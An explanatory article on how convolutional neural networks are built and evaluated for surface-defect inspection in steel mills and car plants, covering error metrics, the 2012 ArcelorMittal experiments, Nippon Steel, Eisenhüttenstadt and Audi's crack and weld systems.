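# Convolutional networks in factory inspection and medical imaging since 2012

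## How convolutional networks inspect images and how their errors are counted

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into a decision. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) traces the use of these networks back to character recognition in the 1990s. From 2012 on, the networks spread through research contests and then into steel mills, car plants and hospitals, where engineers and doctors use them to look for defects and disease. A photograph of a steel strip and a chest X-ray both enter the network as grids of numbers. In both settings, most images show nothing wrong, and somebody has to decide how many missed cases and how many false alarms are tolerable.

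### From pixels to a score

In a greyscale image each number gives the brightness of one pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image consists of three such grids. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, perhaps three rows by three. The program lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes down the sum. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and does the same again until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a new grid, the output map. For the value at row r and column c of one output map the formula is

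y(r, c) = f( b + Σ w(m, u, v) · x(m, r + u, c + v) )

Here x holds the input maps, numbered by m (three of them for a colour image), and w holds the weights, with one small grid for each input map. The sum runs over every input map and every position (u, v) in the filter. The constant b shifts the result up or down. The function f is nonlinear and may, for instance, replace every negative value with zero. Without f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

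*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with the bias b set to zero and no activation function f. The image has the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and the filter has the rows 0 1 and 2 3. With the filter at the top left of the image, the sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, so a 3×3 image produces a 2×2 map.

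A filter with suitable weights detects a particular pattern. One textbook example has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. On an image of a black band against white, it outputs 1 at the edge where white turns to black, −1 at the edge where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. A dark vertical scratch on bright metal would produce much the same pair of responses. A convolutional layer in practice applies many filters at once and makes one output map from each.

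Max-pooling usually comes next. The program divides each map into small, non-overlapping blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so a block containing 19, 25, 37 and 43 becomes 43. Pooling with two-by-two blocks halves the map's height and width but keeps a strong response wherever in the block it occurred. Further convolutional layers then process the smaller maps. Each of their values depends on a wider patch of the original image, so early layers can respond to edges and later ones to larger structures made up of edges.

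Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, the network does not have to learn what a scratch looks like separately for each spot on the sheet. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a set of AI-written lecture notes with runnable code, tests this on a toy task. He trained two networks to tell a plus sign from a circle on images with the shape near the centre, then tested them with the shape in the corners. The convolutional network got every test image right, while a network with separate weights for every pixel got 73.3% right. Position can still affect a convolutional network's results. In a 2011 conference paper, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues shifted their training photographs of toy objects by up to 5%, and the average test error fell from 7.86% to 4.71%. The shifts should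 not have helped if position made no difference to their network. Birchfield's network discards all information about position just before its last layer, and theirs did not, which probably explains the difference.

After the last pooling step the program strings the remaining numbers into one list and passes it to a fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of every number on the list. The final layer has one output for each class, say "sound" and "defective". The softmax function turns these raw outputs z into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

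p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The softmax formula converts raw outputs of 0 for "sound" and 2 for "defective" into scores of 0.12 and 0.88. The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right in 88% of the cases it scores at 0.88.

### Learned filters in place of designed ones

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using labelled images. For each image the program computes a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the correct class. The loss for the part in the example is 0.13 if the part is defective and 2.13 if it is sound. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first to find how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the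 next handful of images. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this with its edge filter. Starting from random values and given only the image and the desired output, one run arrived after ten rounds at weights of 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that a person had chosen.

Until about 2012, engineers mostly chose by hand the measurements, called features, that seemed likely to separate one kind of image from another, such as the directions of edges around a point or the contrast between a pixel and its neighbours. A separate program, the classifier, then learned to tell the classes apart from those measurements alone. Choosing the features was the weak point for inspection. The choice strongly affects the result, and Masci, Giusti and colleagues (2013), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Image Segmentation with Max-Pooling Convolutional Networks*, call the search for the right ones "a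 cumbersome task". A new product or kind of flaw could mean starting the search again. A convolutional network learns the features and the classifier together from the labelled images.

Hand design still helped on some images. Cireşan and colleagues cut the error on the toy photographs from 7.86% to 3.94% by putting a fixed, hand-made contrast filter in front of the network. The filter had little or no effect on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. They noted that the toy collection had only five different training objects per class, so prior knowledge may count for more where examples vary little. Factories often have the same problem, because a good plant makes few defective parts to photograph.

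A network trained on few examples can also overfit, which means it memorises its training images and learns little that carries over to new ones. Birchfield trained a network on 12 noisy pictures of plus signs and circles. It classified all 12 correctly but only 72.7% of 150 new ones. Adding flipped and slightly rotated copies of the 12 raised that figure to 95.3%. On 80 real photographs of cats and trucks, the same method raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80.6%, so altered copies are a poor substitute for new images. Because of overfitting, a network's score on its training images is almost no guide to its accuracy on new ones, so developers keep a separate test set.

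### Classifying, locating and outlining

Classification assigns a label to the whole image without showing where a flaw is. Detection adds a box around each object or flaw. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest organisers score a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and they normally require a score of at least 0.5. They relax this threshold for small objects, because a box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 scores only 0.25 even if it is off by just five pixels on each side. The same problem arises in scoring detectors of pinholes or tiny polyps.

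Segmentation labels every pixel, which gives the outline of a defect and hence its size. Preparing the training images takes more work, because someone has to trace each defect by hand. Segmentation can also be used to decide whether to flag an image. Masci and colleagues, who worked on steel, counted the pixels their network marked as defective and flagged the image when the count passed a set limit.

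### The turning point of 2011 and 2012

Few of these ingredients were new. Schmidhuber (2013), in the historical note *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, credits Kunihiko Fukushima with the layered convolutional design in 1979 and Yann LeCun's group with training such layers by backpropagation in 1989. The missing element had been speed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory, IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, wrote its networks for graphics processors, video-game chips that carry out many small calculations at once. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, report a speedup of 50 to 100 times over ordinary code. For a collection of about a million Chinese characters, this cut training time from more than a year to a few days.

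The laboratory then began winning contests: Chinese handwriting recognition in May 2011, traffic-sign recognition that August, and two biomedical contests in 2012. In the traffic-sign final, its network misclassified 0.56% of the signs, while the human test subjects misclassified 1.16% on average, according to Schmidhuber's *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (2021).

Convolutional networks became famous through ImageNet, a competition in which programs had to name the object in a photograph from among 1,000 categories. The usual measure counted an error when the right name was missing from a program's five best guesses. The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features and separate classifiers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that a University of Toronto team entered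 in 2012, which had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used designed features. A year later the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks, and by 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, below the roughly 5% that Birchfield gives for a trained human.

Researchers disagree about who deserves the credit. Schmidhuber dates the revolution to 2011, notes that his group at IDSIA won four contests before the Toronto entry, and maintains that Toronto adopted his group's networks. Russakovsky and colleagues place the turning point in 2012 and credit the Toronto team. IDSIA's wins did come first, but how much the Toronto network owed to them is harder to establish. Both groups also drew on older work, and IDSIA's 2011 paper cites several earlier convolutional networks on graphics processors.

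Schmidhuber's note, dated 20 December 2013, is also an early statement that the method had reached industry. It names ArcelorMittal, then the world's largest steel producer, as a user of his group's methods for detecting and classifying defects in material. It lists an unnamed "leading automotive supplier" among other users, and describes biomedical imaging as one of the most important applications, with cancer prognosis and the detection of plaque in heart scans as examples. This is the group's own account, in a document largely concerned with establishing its priority, and it gives no figures for any of these uses. The steel claim has some support, because an ArcelorMittal researcher co-wrote the paper by Masci and colleagues, which reports an experiment on images from a production plant, but the note gives readers no way to check the claim about the automotive supplier.

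### Counting the errors

Contests rank networks by a single error rate, but in inspection a single rate can be badly misleading. Birchfield trained a network on photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, with only 90 trucks against 400 images of each other class. It labelled 50.3% of the test images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, but it recognised only 13 of the 150 trucks, which would make it nearly useless if trucks were the defects.

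Inspectors therefore count misses and false alarms separately. A miss, which factories call an escape, is a defect or disease that the system fails to flag. A false alarm, which factories call a false reject, is a sound part or healthy patient that the system flags. Sensitivity is the share of defective parts or ill patients that the system flags, 9% for the trucks. Specificity is the share of sound parts or healthy patients that it passes. For the trucks this is high, 98.9%, because a system that flags almost nothing raises few false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are defective or ill. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

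All these figures depend on a reference standard, which is the label taken as true when a system is scored. The standard may be, for instance, a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of experts, and it can be wrong. When Cireşan and colleagues looked through the 23 handwritten digits that their best system had misread, they found that some were mislabelled.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common defects are. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts, of which 10 are defective, and inspects them with a system that has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. On average the counts are these:

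| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sound parts | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All parts | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The system catches about 9.5 defects and raises about 200 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is 9.5 divided by 209.3, or about 4.5%, so a worker who checks the flagged parts will find more than twenty sound parts for every defective one. If one part in ten were defective, the same system's positive predictive value would be 84%. At one defect per thousand parts, the system would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half its flags to be correct. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a machine that passed every part without inspecting it would be right 99.9% of the time.

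The same arithmetic applies to disease screening. With one ill person per thousand and the same sensitivity and specificity, a clinic would call back about 200 healthy people for every nine or ten patients it found. A false alarm in a factory leads to a second look or a scrapped part, but in a clinic it leads to further tests and worry for a healthy person, and a miss may delay treatment.

The number of misses and false alarms depends on a system's threshold, the score above which it flags an image. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 gives one miss and no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both defects but gives two false alarms. AUC measures how well a system ranks images, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing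 to 1 for perfect ranking. In the example, the defective part scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. AUC does not depend on how rare defects are, so a system with a high AUC can still produce the many false alarms shown in the table.

A plant or clinic can also have people decide the cases where the network is unsure. Cireşan and colleagues tested this on 12,569 traffic signs, where their network had an error rate of 0.54%. Setting aside the 1% of signs on which it was least confident cut the error on the rest to 0.24%, and setting aside 6.67%, or about 840 signs, left a single mistake. They chose these cut-offs using the test images themselves, so the results are probably slightly optimistic. It is safer to choose the cut-off on one set of images and measure the errors on another.

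Even a clean test measures a network's performance only on images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network processes in use and those it was trained on, caused for example by a new camera, a new steel grade or a different mix of patients. A network that performed well before the shift may then make more errors without any outward sign of a fault.

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the defect or disease. If a plant photographed all its defective parts under one lamp and all its sound parts under another, a network could score perfectly by telling the lamps apart. The ImageNet organisers had a related concern in 2011, when they began asking for an object's position as well as its name to test whether programs had learned what the object looked like or only its usual surroundings.

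External validation means testing on images from sites, machines or periods not used in training. It can expose both problems, unless the new site shares the old one's quirks. ImageNet's organisers gathered new test images and kept the labels secret, but they took the images from the same kinds of websites as the training images, so the test was not external. The equivalent for a hospital would be to test a network on new patients photographed with the camera that took the training images.

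## Steel strip inspection from the 2012 ArcelorMittal experiment to whole mills

A steelworks makes strip by casting molten steel into thick slabs and rolling them thinner in stages. Hot rolling comes first, followed by pickling in acid to remove the oxide crust (scale), cold rolling, heat treatment and often a zinc coating. A flaw from one stage usually survives later ones, so a plant that inspects only the finished product may make a lot of bad steel before anyone notices. Mills have therefore traditionally posted inspectors at the exit of every stage.

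Steel strip is hard to inspect by eye. In *Development of Automatic Steel Surface Inspection System toward Digital Transformation*, Konno, Shiibara and colleagues (2024) describe coils one to several kilometres long and one to two metres wide. On coating lines the strip runs at 10 to 20 kilometres an hour, and its flaws range from a few tenths of a millimetre to several metres. They work for Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, which installed its first in-house inspection system in 1998.

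### How a mill inspects moving strip

Nippon Steel's first camera design lights the strip with a rod-shaped lamp and photographs the same spot from at least two angles. One view captures mirror-like reflections and the other captures scattered light. Dirt looks dark in both. A sliver, a thin flap of metal on the surface, looks dark in the mirror view and bright in the scattered one, while a scratch looks the opposite. Good lighting thus prevents many false alarms before any software runs. On hot rolling lines, water-cooled jackets protect the equipment and a stream of air keeps the dust off.

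To find suspect regions, the computer then evens out differences in brightness caused by the lens and lamps, marks every pixel above an upper brightness limit or below a lower one, and joins neighbouring marked pixels into candidates. Strict limits miss faint defects, which no later step can recover, but loose limits can produce so many candidates that the computer falls behind, runs out of room for waiting images and leaves a stretch of strip uninspected. Konno and colleagues want engineers to adjust this step until it misses no harmful defect, so the next step has to discard many harmless marks.

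The next step is classification, in which the older systems measure features of each candidate defect and use if-then rules or a trained classifier to assign a defect name and a severity. An experienced inspector labels the training examples by eye, so the classifier can only be as consistent as that inspector.

At Nippon Steel, the software shows inspectors where the defects are and alerts them so they don't overlook any. Plant staff then decide whether the coil can go to the customer. Engineers use the same records to find which stage caused a defect.

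### The 2012 experiment

The first well-documented use of a convolutional network on steel replaced only the classification step. In *Steel Defect Classification with Max-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Masci, Meier and colleagues from IDSIA and ArcelorMittal worked with images of seven kinds of defect from a production line. Segmentation software had already cut the defects out of the camera pictures, and the researchers resized each cutout to 150 by 150 pixels. They trained a seven-layer network on 2,281 of these images and tested it on 646 others. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on hand-designed features, both singly and in committees of several classifiers.

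The error rates correspond to these numbers of test images:

| Classifier | Error rate | Errors in 646 images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single hand-designed feature | 15.48% | 100 |
| Best committee of such classifiers | 10.99% | 71 |
| Convolutional network, reported result | 6.97% | 45 |
| Same design, best of five full training runs | 6.81% | 44 |
| Same design, worst of five full training runs | 10.06% | 65 |

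The last two rows matter because each run starts from different random weights and ends with a different network. The reported result is near the good end of the range. Even the worst run beat the best single feature by 35 images, which is a convincing lead. The lead over the committee is much less secure, because it falls from 27 images in the best run to six in the worst.

A mill would have to choose one trained network to install, but the experiment offered no sound way to choose. The training images also served as the validation set, which developers normally use to compare candidates before the final test. Because networks overfit, developers could not have used a good score on those images to distinguish the run with 44 errors from the run with 65. The test also had only 646 images, so a measured error rate of 6.97% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 9%.

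The test also excluded errors from the segmentation stage. Every image showed a defect that the earlier software had already found, so the 6.97% error rate measures how often defects were misclassified, not how often they were missed or falsely reported. A scratch too faint for the segmentation software to detect was never counted. Classification is useful in a mill because slivers and scratches have different causes and need different repairs, but a plant cannot use this result to estimate how many bad coils will reach its customers.

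Resizing images to a square was another weakness, because it distorts the shape of a long scratch and removes information about a defect's size. *Multi-scale pyramidal pooling network for generic steel defect classification* (Masci, Meier and colleagues, 2013) removed the need for resizing by adding a pooling layer that summarises each feature map at several scales and outputs the same number of values whatever the image size. The network was tested on an industrial steel problem with images of unequal size, which existing networks could not process, and it substantially outperformed methods with hand-designed features.

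### Scanning a whole image in one pass

Other work from 2013 addressed segmentation. A network that classifies small patches can also outline defects if the program centres a patch on each pixel in turn and the network classifies that pixel from its surroundings. The results are good, but the method requires an enormous amount of computation. *Fast Image Scanning with Deep Max-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Giusti, Cireşan and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image and a network that needs 95 by 95 pixel patches. The program must process 262,144 patches, and patches centred on side-by-side pixels share 94 of their 95 columns, so it repeats many of the same calculations.

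A network without pooling needs to run each filter over the whole image only once, because the values for every patch can be taken from the shared map. With max-pooling, a single shared map no longer contains the values for every patch, because the pooled values depend on where the patch begins. For example, keeping the larger value of each pair in the row 6, 2, 3, 9, 1, 4 gives 6, 9, 4 if the pairs start at the first value. A patch that begins at the second value needs the pairs (2, 3) and (9, 1), which give 3 and 9, and the 3 is missing from the first result.

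Giusti and colleagues solve the problem by pooling from every possible starting point and keeping each result as a separate fragment. Two-by-two pooling has four starting points, so each pooling layer turns one fragment into four, and the four pooling layers in the example network produce 256 fragments. Together, these small fragments hold the values for every patch in the image, and the output is identical to that of patch-by-patch scanning.

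For the example network, the one-pass method cuts the arithmetic in the convolutional layers from about 63,600 billion operations to 82 billion, a factor of 780. In timing tests, patch-by-patch code took nearly seven hours for one image in Matlab, a convenient but slow programming environment, and heavily optimised patch code on a graphics processor took about eight minutes. The one-pass method took 15 seconds in Matlab without a graphics processor, 33 times faster than the optimised code.

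The segmentation paper by Masci and colleagues, from the same year, extended the method to training. One pixel can be the largest value in several fragments, so during backpropagation the program adds up the corrections from all of them. The researchers reported a 1,500-fold speed-up on the steel images, but this was relative to patch scanning in Matlab, which is slow. The new method was also written in Matlab. Compared with patch code on a graphics processor, training on microscope images of brain tissue ran 17 times faster for one network and 23 times faster for a larger one. This comparison somewhat understates the gain, because the new method ran on an ordinary processor. Accuracy hardly changed, with 6.8% of pixels wrong, compared with 6.6% for the patch-trained network.

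The steel test in that paper was small. ArcelorMittal supplied 534 images from a production plant, many badly over- or underexposed. Seventy of the images contained one type of defect that is hard to see. Half the images went into training and a quarter into validation, which left about 130 for the test. The network made three mistakes and also found three defects that the annotators had mislabelled.

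If defects were spread proportionally, 17 or 18 of the test images had one. The sensitivity was only about 83% if all three mistakes were misses, and the specificity was about 97% if all three were false alarms. Eighteen defects are far too few to establish a miss rate. The defects were also large. The threshold for flagging an image was 5,000 marked pixels, which is nearly 4% of the picture at full resolution and half the smallest area that the researchers thought such a defect could have.

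Speed was the stronger result. The network trained in two hours and then took 0.07 seconds per image on a desktop processor. Strip moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels 39 centimetres in that time, so one such computer could keep up with a camera if each image covers at least that length of strip.

### Public test images and what they leave out

ArcelorMittal did not release its 534 images, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Much of the later research uses two public collections, both described in *Applying Deep Learning to Defect Detection in Steel Manufacturing* (Noé, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The Severstal collection, named after a Russian steelmaker, has 18,074 images, of which 12,568 are for training, with outlines of four classes of defect. The NEU collection has 1,800 greyscale images of hot-rolled strip in six classes: crazing (a net of fine cracks), inclusions, patches, pitted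 surface, rolled-in scale and scratches. NEU stands for Northeastern University, which the review places in Boston, but Song's *Solid Surfaces, Defects and Detection* gives its address as Shenyang, China.

Networks now classify the defects in the NEU dataset almost perfectly. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained four standard convolutional networks on it, and the best classified 268 of 270 test images correctly (99.26%). Mill operators could learn very little from that number, for several reasons.

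NEU has no images of sound steel, so the test cannot produce a false alarm. On a real line, nearly everything the camera photographs is sound, and most candidate defects may be dirt or water. NEU has 300 images of each of its six classes, whereas in a mill some defects occur every hour and others once a year. The test images may also closely resemble the training images. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya could not reconstruct which images came from the same production run, and a random split may put one view of a stretch of strip in the training set and another in the test set.

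They then degraded the test images by applying blur, a change of brightness and random noise, each with a probability of 70% per image. The network classified 237 of the 270 images correctly at the mildest setting, 104 at the next and 91 at the strongest. Guessing would give about 45. The strongest setting changed brightness by at most 36% but added heavy noise. Some of the drop probably comes from the training, which included flips, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast, but no blur or noise. A mill could train on degraded images too, but it would first have to know how its own dust, vibration and ageing lamps affect the pictures, which cannot be learned from NEU.

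The same system sends a case to a person when the network's top score is below 0.90 or when the two highest scores are close together. This rule caught both errors on clean images, but it sent 237 of the 270 images to human review, nearly all of them correctly classified. At this limit, the network would save an inspector little work. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose 0.90 from experience, without tuning it, so a better setting may exist.

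Finding a defect is much harder than naming one. Detection is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP). The program lowers the threshold step by step, averages the precision over all levels of sensitivity for each class, and then averages over the classes. A box counts as correct if its overlap score is at least 0.5, the ImageNet organisers' usual requirement. Rajesh (2026), in *TEEP-RCNN*, reports 73.3% on NEU for his own detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. He gives 76.2% for YOLOv11m, a popular design that predicts boxes in a single step, and 83.1% for a design based on transformers, networks that can directly relate distant parts of an image. His detector's score drops to 37.9% when he also averages over stricter overlap requirements.

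Crazing remains the hardest class for Rajesh's detector and for YOLOv11m. Rajesh attributes this to its texture, which spreads over the whole picture. Inconsistent labels may also contribute, because a net of fine cracks has no clear edge and two annotators could easily draw different boxes around it.

Other researchers change the filters, because the usual small square ones are poorly suited to long scratches. *SPDCN* (2026) introduces long, narrow filters whose sampling points can shift to follow the shape of a defect. On public steel images, the defect areas it marks overlap the true ones better than those marked by U-Net and DeepLabV3+, two widely used segmentation networks.

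All these detectors need labelled defects, and a mill that starts a new product has few. Kuang (2026), in *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection*, tested detection with only ten labelled images per class. A small standard detector, YOLOv8n, reached a mAP of 34.1% on NEU. Kuang then added a copy of every training image with the important contours tinted. The program finds these contours by tracing the edges in the image and computing each edge's signed area, the area between the curve and the straight line that joins its ends. Bends and loops score high. With these copies, the same detector reached 58.3%. The advantage shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, so the method is useful mainly in the first weeks of a product's life. Even then, a detector with a mAP of 58.3% misses many defects or raises many false alarms. Another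 way around the shortage is anomaly detection, which learns only from images of sound steel, and car makers have more reason to use it.

### Deployment at Nippon Steel

Nippon Steel had about 100 surface inspection systems in 2023, at casting machines, strip mills, plate mills and wire mills. This total should not be read as a count of convolutional networks, because most of the company's experience is with brightness limits, hand-designed features and the classifiers described above. Its researchers began studying deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, in 2016, and the systems have used graphics processors for real-time inspection since 2018.

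The deep-learning model that Konno and colleagues describe assigns a defect type to every pixel, so it finds and classifies defects in one step. It needs more training data than a single line can easily supply. The company therefore agreed on common names and labelling rules for defects, pooled images from its steelworks across Japan and trained one model for all of them. In a trial on pickling lines, the model was significantly more accurate than the older method. By October 2024 the company had decided to adopt it in production and planned to introduce it one steelworks at a time.

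The researchers do not say how many systems already use deep learning, and they give no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The gradual introduction suggests that many of the 100 were still running on older methods in 2024. For some defects this is deliberate, because Konno and colleagues found that conventional image processing should stay in use for rare defects, which give a network too few examples to learn from, and for defects with a clear and stable shape. They also found that a network stays accurate only if engineers keep collecting images and retraining it, work that a score on a fixed set like NEU does not measure. The report is a plant's own account, and its unusual frankness about these limits makes it more credible, although it does not quantify "significantly".

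### The coil map at Eisenhüttenstadt

ArcelorMittal's works at Eisenhüttenstadt, in eastern Germany, went further and connected the inspection of finished strip to the casting of the steel, using software from Smart Steel Technologies, a Berlin company. AIST's *Systematic Application of AI to Quality Optimization From Steelmaking to Galvanizing* (2021), an article in a steel industry magazine, explains how the software works. All six of its writers worked for the supplier.

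When the mill's existing camera system on the hot rolling, pickling or galvanizing line detects a surface irregularity, it sends the image to a convolutional network that the supplier has adapted to that line. According to the supplier, the cameras' original classifiers had trouble telling slivers from scratches.

Comparing lines is harder because the mill uncoils the strip, turns it over, cuts it, welds pieces together and trims the edges between lines, so a position measured at hot rolling no longer applies at galvanizing. The software reads these operations from the plant's production records and converts all positions into one set of coordinates, the central coil map. An engineer can select a sliver on the finished strip and see pictures of the same place from earlier lines. This also helps with false alarms, since a drop of water is unlikely to appear in the same place twice.

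The software traces each defect on the coil back to the strand of cast steel that the slab came from. It divides the strand into short segments, for example 50 centimetres long, and links each one to its casting speed, temperature, chemical composition and other data. Statistical models then estimate how many slivers a given combination of settings will cause, and the software searches for settings that cause fewer.

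*Optimized production of automotive steel sheet through application of AI* (Bösler, Henrich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rate of slivers on steel for visible car parts fell by more than 50% and that the mill had completed the validation in production. This is stronger evidence than a result on public images because it comes from steel on a real production line. However, the supplier, Smart Steel Technologies, is reporting its own result, and three of the paper's four authors are from the company.

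The figure is also only indirect evidence about the networks. Slivers became rarer because the casting changed, so the classification must have been good enough to guide the choice of better settings. But the article gives no error rates for the classifiers, so how often they were wrong is unknown. The measurement may also be flawed. The optimisation target comes from automatic inspection at the galvanizing line, and if a new classifier labels fewer marks as slivers than the old one did, the recorded rate falls even when the steel stays the same. A count by human inspectors before and after the change would rule this out.

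The supplier gives less evidence for its other claims. In *Tackling the Last Efficiency Frontier in Steel Manufacturing through AI*, a set of company slides, Daldrop states that the company's networks "significantly outperform" conventional systems but gives no comparison. He is more specific about a tool engineers use to build training sets, which he says searches 100 million defect images in a tenth of a second. Camera makers have also begun to offer their own networks. ISRA VISION's *Steel Inspection for Quality Excellence* advertises a deep-learning classifier that adapts to new kinds of defect more easily than hand-written rules.

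### Networks that mills build themselves

Some steelmakers develop their own networks instead of relying on a supplier. At Andernach in Germany, thyssenkrupp makes thin steel for food and drink cans, and its inspection system could sort pictures of damaged edges only into rough groups such as cracks and holes. thyssenkrupp's *How Deep Learning models are revolutionizing quality assurance*, an undated company article, describes how two of its data scientists took two weeks to develop a convolutional network that sorts the pictures more finely, grouping defects that share a cause. They started from a network already trained on other images. They labelled a few examples per class, used a rough first model to sort hundreds of thousands of stored pictures, corrected a sample of the results and trained again.

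The company's only evidence of accuracy is its remark that experts could no longer tell the model's judgements from a person's. It also treats a low score as a sign that an image may show a new type of defect, but a network can give a high softmax score to something absent from its training data. New types of defect also require new labelled images and retraining.

解 (2026) describes a more recent system at Delong Steel in Xingtai, China, in *AI当“质检员”，带钢告别“摸黑生产”*, a report for the newspaper *Hebei Daily*. Six cameras photograph both sides of the strip just before it is coiled, taking about 1,200 pictures per coil. The mill's own team labelled 200,000 pictures of 23 classes of defect over three months. According to the report, the project began in 2024, took 18 months and went into service in early 2025, but these dates cannot all be right.

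Before the system arrived, the strip moved too fast for anyone to inspect by eye. When a customer complained, the mill had no record to check and usually paid. Even a mediocre detector can be worth having under those conditions, though it would have to be better to replace a trained inspector at Nippon Steel.

Delong puts the accuracy of its system at 90%, but the newspaper does not explain what the percentage measures. If one picture in ten were wrong, each coil would have 120 wrong pictures. If one listed defect in ten had the wrong name, a coil like the one the reporter saw, whose entries included two lengthwise cracks, three scratches and a patch of peeling, might have one error or none. Neither reading gives the number of defects the system missed.

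## Car bodies and car parts, where defects are rare

Car makers stamp some steel strip into doors, bonnets and wings, and the sheet can tear if stamping stretches it too far. A good press shop produces few cracked parts, so a network has few examples to learn from. A large car maker can pool images from many presses until it has enough cracks. A plant that can't do this can train a network on sound parts alone.

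### The crack detector in Audi's press shop

In a press release of 15 October, Audi (2018) announced software that finds and marks fine cracks in pressed sheet metal. Audi was then testing it at its main plant in Ingolstadt, Germany.

Audi already inspected every part straight after pressing. Employees looked the parts over, and conventional image-processing software checked pictures from small cameras in the presses. Staff had to set up the cameras again for each new part. The software regularly reported cracks that weren't there, because changes in lighting or in the metal's surface triggered its simple rules. Audi wanted the network to replace this software.

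According to *BMW AG*, a page by the software supplier Robotron, BMW's older camera check found more than 99% of cracks under stable conditions, but it also mistook rough surfaces and breaks in the oil film for cracks. False alarms were a main reason both companies tried a network.

Audi's IT department and its pressing specialists had worked on the software since mid-2016. They collected several terabytes of images from seven presses at Ingolstadt and from several plants of Volkswagen, Audi's parent company. They marked the cracks pixel by pixel and spent months training the network on several million images. Audi said that collecting and labelling the images were the hardest parts of the project.

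Pictures from many presses show a network more kinds of lighting and surface than pictures from one press. But if most of the cracked parts came from a few presses, the network could learn to recognize those presses instead of the cracks. The pixel labels reduce this risk, because the network has to mark the crack itself. Audi did not say how many of the several million images showed a crack.

In an interview that Audi (2021) published almost three years later, its AI expert Rüdiger Eck said that the network showed the operator a preselection of suspect parts. He expected it to make decisions by itself eventually. A text box on the same page still described the Ingolstadt installation as a pilot project. The interview does not cover what happened to parts outside the preselection. The network would have saved little work if the operator still checked them all, but if the operator no longer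 looked at them, every crack that the network missed would have gone on to the body shop.

Since then Audi has said little about the crack detector. An undated photo caption, Audi's *Smart Production*, states that an algorithm "helps detect cracks" at Ingolstadt. Audi's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 press release, reports more than 100 AI projects in production at various stages but does not mention the detector, and neither does an Audi overview from January 2026. Audi may have dropped the detector or may no longer consider it news.

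Both releases describe newer camera systems instead. One checks that each label on a car has the right text, in the right language, and is in the right place, which saves about a minute per car. Employees still make spot checks, which can reveal errors the system missed. Another system finds weld spatter, drops of metal on the underside of the body that could damage cables. A robot arm now grinds the drops off.

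Audi has never published a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for the crack detector. The company called the software reliable in its announcement, but without these rates nobody outside Audi can compare it with the old cameras or the employees.

### Spot welds checked without pictures

Audi's other early AI system in production monitors spot welds at its plant in Neckarsulm. Spot welding joins two overlapping metal sheets by passing a strong current through them. The fused metal lies between the sheets, where an ordinary camera can't see it, so the software analyses data from the welding machine instead. Its results therefore don't show how well image inspection works.

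The system covers about 1.5 million welds on 300 cars per shift, or 5,000 per car, according to an undated Audi release. Staff previously tested random samples with ultrasound. The release also gives 5,000 as the number of welds tested per car with ultrasound, but that would be every weld, so the figure is probably the total rather than the sample size.

At this volume, even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. If the software wrongly flagged one sound weld in a thousand, employees would have to check about 1,500 sound welds per shift, or five on every car. Audi has not published the actual rate.

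The software also needed retraining before Audi could use it at other plants. Audi was preparing to introduce it in Brussels, Emden and Ingolstadt, and its engineers first had to find out how the weld settings there differed. Distribution shift therefore affects machine data as well as images. Audi also noted that no independent body had yet issued standards or certificates for such systems. Audi worked with the German Association for Quality and two research institutes on a process that would pass an audit.

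### Figures from other plants

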